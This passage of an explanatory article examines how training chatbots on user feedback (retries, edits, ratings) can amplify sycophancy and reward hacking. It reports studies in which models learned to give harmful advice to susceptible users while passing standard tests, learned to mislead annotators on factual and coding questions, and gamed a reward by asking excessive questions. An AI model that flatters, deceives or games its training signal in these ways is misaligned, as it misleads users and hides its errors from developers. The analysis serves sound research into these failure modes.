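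Such targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved those scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the trained model learned to steer people away from booking instead.

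These results show what training can do when some users reward harm, but not how often real users would do so. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users approve of harmful answers, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real people probably do give such feedback. The failed booking result depends on a weaker assumption, because anyone can approve of a lie they cannot check.

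### What people do and what they want on reflection

Someone at a party may eat a whole bowl of crisps yet wish the host hadn't refilled it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to argue that even a company that cares only about its users' happiness will go wrong if it infers what they want from what they do.

Their model describes a person scrolling through a feed. The person has an impulsive side, which continues automatically whenever an item appeals to it, and a reflective side, which decides the rest of the time. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The impulsive side takes over after any item with probability p. In the simplest case, the average session has

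1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items. The first term counts the items the person wanted, and the second counts those they consumed on impulse afterwards. Suppose each wanted item is worth 3 points, and every item costs 1 point of time that the person could have spent elsewhere.

| Version of the feed | Wanted items | Impulsive items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
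| More tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| More worthwhile (q = 0.92, p = 0.5) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 25 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 6 items to 14, so they look equally good in a log of session lengths, but one nearly wipes out the benefit and the other almost triples it. If p rises slightly further, to 0.91, the net benefit falls below zero and a person who foresees this stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly quit.

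Chai's continuation label is the chatbot signal most like a feed's, because it rewards any reply that keeps someone talking. Retries are less like a feed, because someone who regenerates an answer for a work email usually wants a particular result. But regenerating takes one click and the next answer is unpredictable, so in a companion app it could become automatic.

Some evidence from chatbots also suggests that people can approve of answers that don't benefit them. In experiments about personal conflicts, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated a sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. They also became less willing to repair the conflict.

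*Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude. Conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, or to hand over personal decisions, got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret, but above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. People can't mark an answer down for misleading them until they find out that it did. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show that the risky advice caused the approval.

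One response is to collect feedback later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome of following a chatbot's advice before they rate the advice. With real logs, a developer could wait to see whether the user comes back with the same problem. This would catch some failures that an immediate retry misses, but logs don't record many outcomes, such as an argument with a friend.

### Would paid annotators do better?

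Paid annotators are the usual alternative to users, but they have biases too, and they are paid whether or not a response works. A user who will send the email or run the code has a reason to care whether it works. This is the best argument for learning from users despite the problems described above.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared how much the two groups favoured agreement. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer validated the user's claims, and whether those claims were true. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, people preferred the more validating answer to the less validating one. The crowdworkers' preferences come from a dataset that Anthropic published, and the users' from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers to their own questions.

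| Type of conversation | Paid crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena users |
|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 |
| Moral or personal claims that were invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 |

Users and crowdworkers were similar overall, and much of their preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when the stakes were high, users favoured validation more and crowdworkers favoured it less. Having a stake may therefore make people better judges of whether code runs but worse judges of whether they treated a friend badly. The comparison can't prove this, because the two datasets contain different conversations and answers from different models. A third dataset, collected from annotators in five countries to study diverse values, showed almost no overall preference for agreement (+1.5), so how a developer collects judgements matters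 as well as who makes them.

Annotators are also harder to target. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. As evidence that such tricks exist, they cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on annotators' feedback led models to mislead the annotators on factual and coding questions.

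Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Suppose a model agrees with false claims 30% of the time, and people prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. Training to DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and the model agrees with false claims 76% of the time. With β = 1, which keeps the model much closer to the original, it agrees 34% of the time.

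*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism more generally and shows that a small amount of training increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase. In the example, subtracting 0.2 from the reward of every agreeing answer would be enough. But a developer who also penalised agreement with true claims would train the model to contradict people who are right.

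Mixing signals seems to weaken the effect. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The reward model chose among up to 32 answers to prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over users' judgements. This did not much change the share of answers that took over users' judgements, even though users' own ratings seemed to favour such answers.

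### When the trained model shapes the next log

Users' responses to a released model become the next round of training data, which can correct some mistakes. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that real users are less forgiving than a benchmark, so each trick the model finds "essentially becomes a bug report". In Composer's case, this feedback corrected the model's habit of asking too many questions.

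The loop can't correct errors that users don't notice. If users don't retry a confident wrong answer, a rule like Chai's labels it acceptable, and the next model learns to write more answers like it. The retry rate falls with each round of training, so the model appears to the developer to be steadily improving.

The loop also changes which users appear in the log. In a hypothetical example, half of a chatbot's users like flattery and half dislike it. If a flattering model keeps 90% of the first group and 70% of the second after each update, people who like flattery make up 78% of the remaining users after five updates. A developer who then asks users what they want will find that most want flattery. *Who's in Charge?* raises the possibility that new Claude models may similarly change who uses Claude, who rates it and how they behave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after OpenAI released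 the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let customers choose a friendlier personality.

Heavy users have more influence because they contribute more actions to the log. If 5% of users each send 60 messages a day and the rest each send 4, the 5% write 44% of the messages. If they also regenerate 20% of answers and the others regenerate 5%, they supply 76% of the retries. Some signals are also more common in particular uses. Hearts at Meta AI clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and training on them increased hearts most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

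The extra weight that heavy users get in the data is more worrying because they may not be the people who benefit most from the product. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab stresses that this is a correlation. Heavy use may worsen these outcomes, or lonely people may use a chatbot more because they are lonely. Either explanation is a reason not to let this group's habits set the model's behaviour for everyone. Giving each user equal weight would stop heavy users from counting more than others, but the data would still leave out people who have stopped using the product.

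### Are edits harder to game than retries?

Edits should be harder to game when people check the text carefully and the developer trains on the corrected words instead of the amount of editing. If the user misses an error, a rule that treats every answer without a retry as acceptable rewards that error, and so does a rule that rewards answers for needing few edits. A preference pair made from an edit gives the error little or no credit, because it appears in both the draft and the edited text. Imitating the edited text falls in between, since it teaches the model any errors the user left in but doesn't reward it for hiding them.

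Edits are also less likely to reward flattery. Someone who asks for a letter to a landlord will delete a sentence praising their question before sending the letter, and a doctor has no use for compliments in a medical note. Edits also discourage safe, vague answers, because the user still has to add the details, and the pair of drafts records what they added. These advantages are inferences, since no experiment has trained the same model on retries and on edits and compared how much it flattered people or hid errors.

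A model can still game a reward based on edits, as Composer did by asking excessive questions. Training only on corrected text wouldn't have rewarded the model for avoiding risky changes, but it wouldn't have penalised that either, because users can't correct code the model didn't write.

Personal messages are a harder case. *Who's in Charge?* describes around 50 instances in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, to recipients such as partners or relatives, and often regretted it at once. One said "it wasn't me". Others in the study sent the model's drafts almost word for word and came straight back for the next one. If drafts were scored by how little users edited them, these would rank among the model's best. The paper also cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted the opinions in people's finished texts, so even an edited text may partly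 reflect the model's view instead of the user's.

Edits can also introduce a user's mistakes into training more directly than retries do. Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that a broken boiler entitles them to stop paying rent. If they regenerate a legally correct letter, the model learns only that someone rejected it. If they edit the letter to say they will stop paying, the false claim becomes part of the text the model learns to write.
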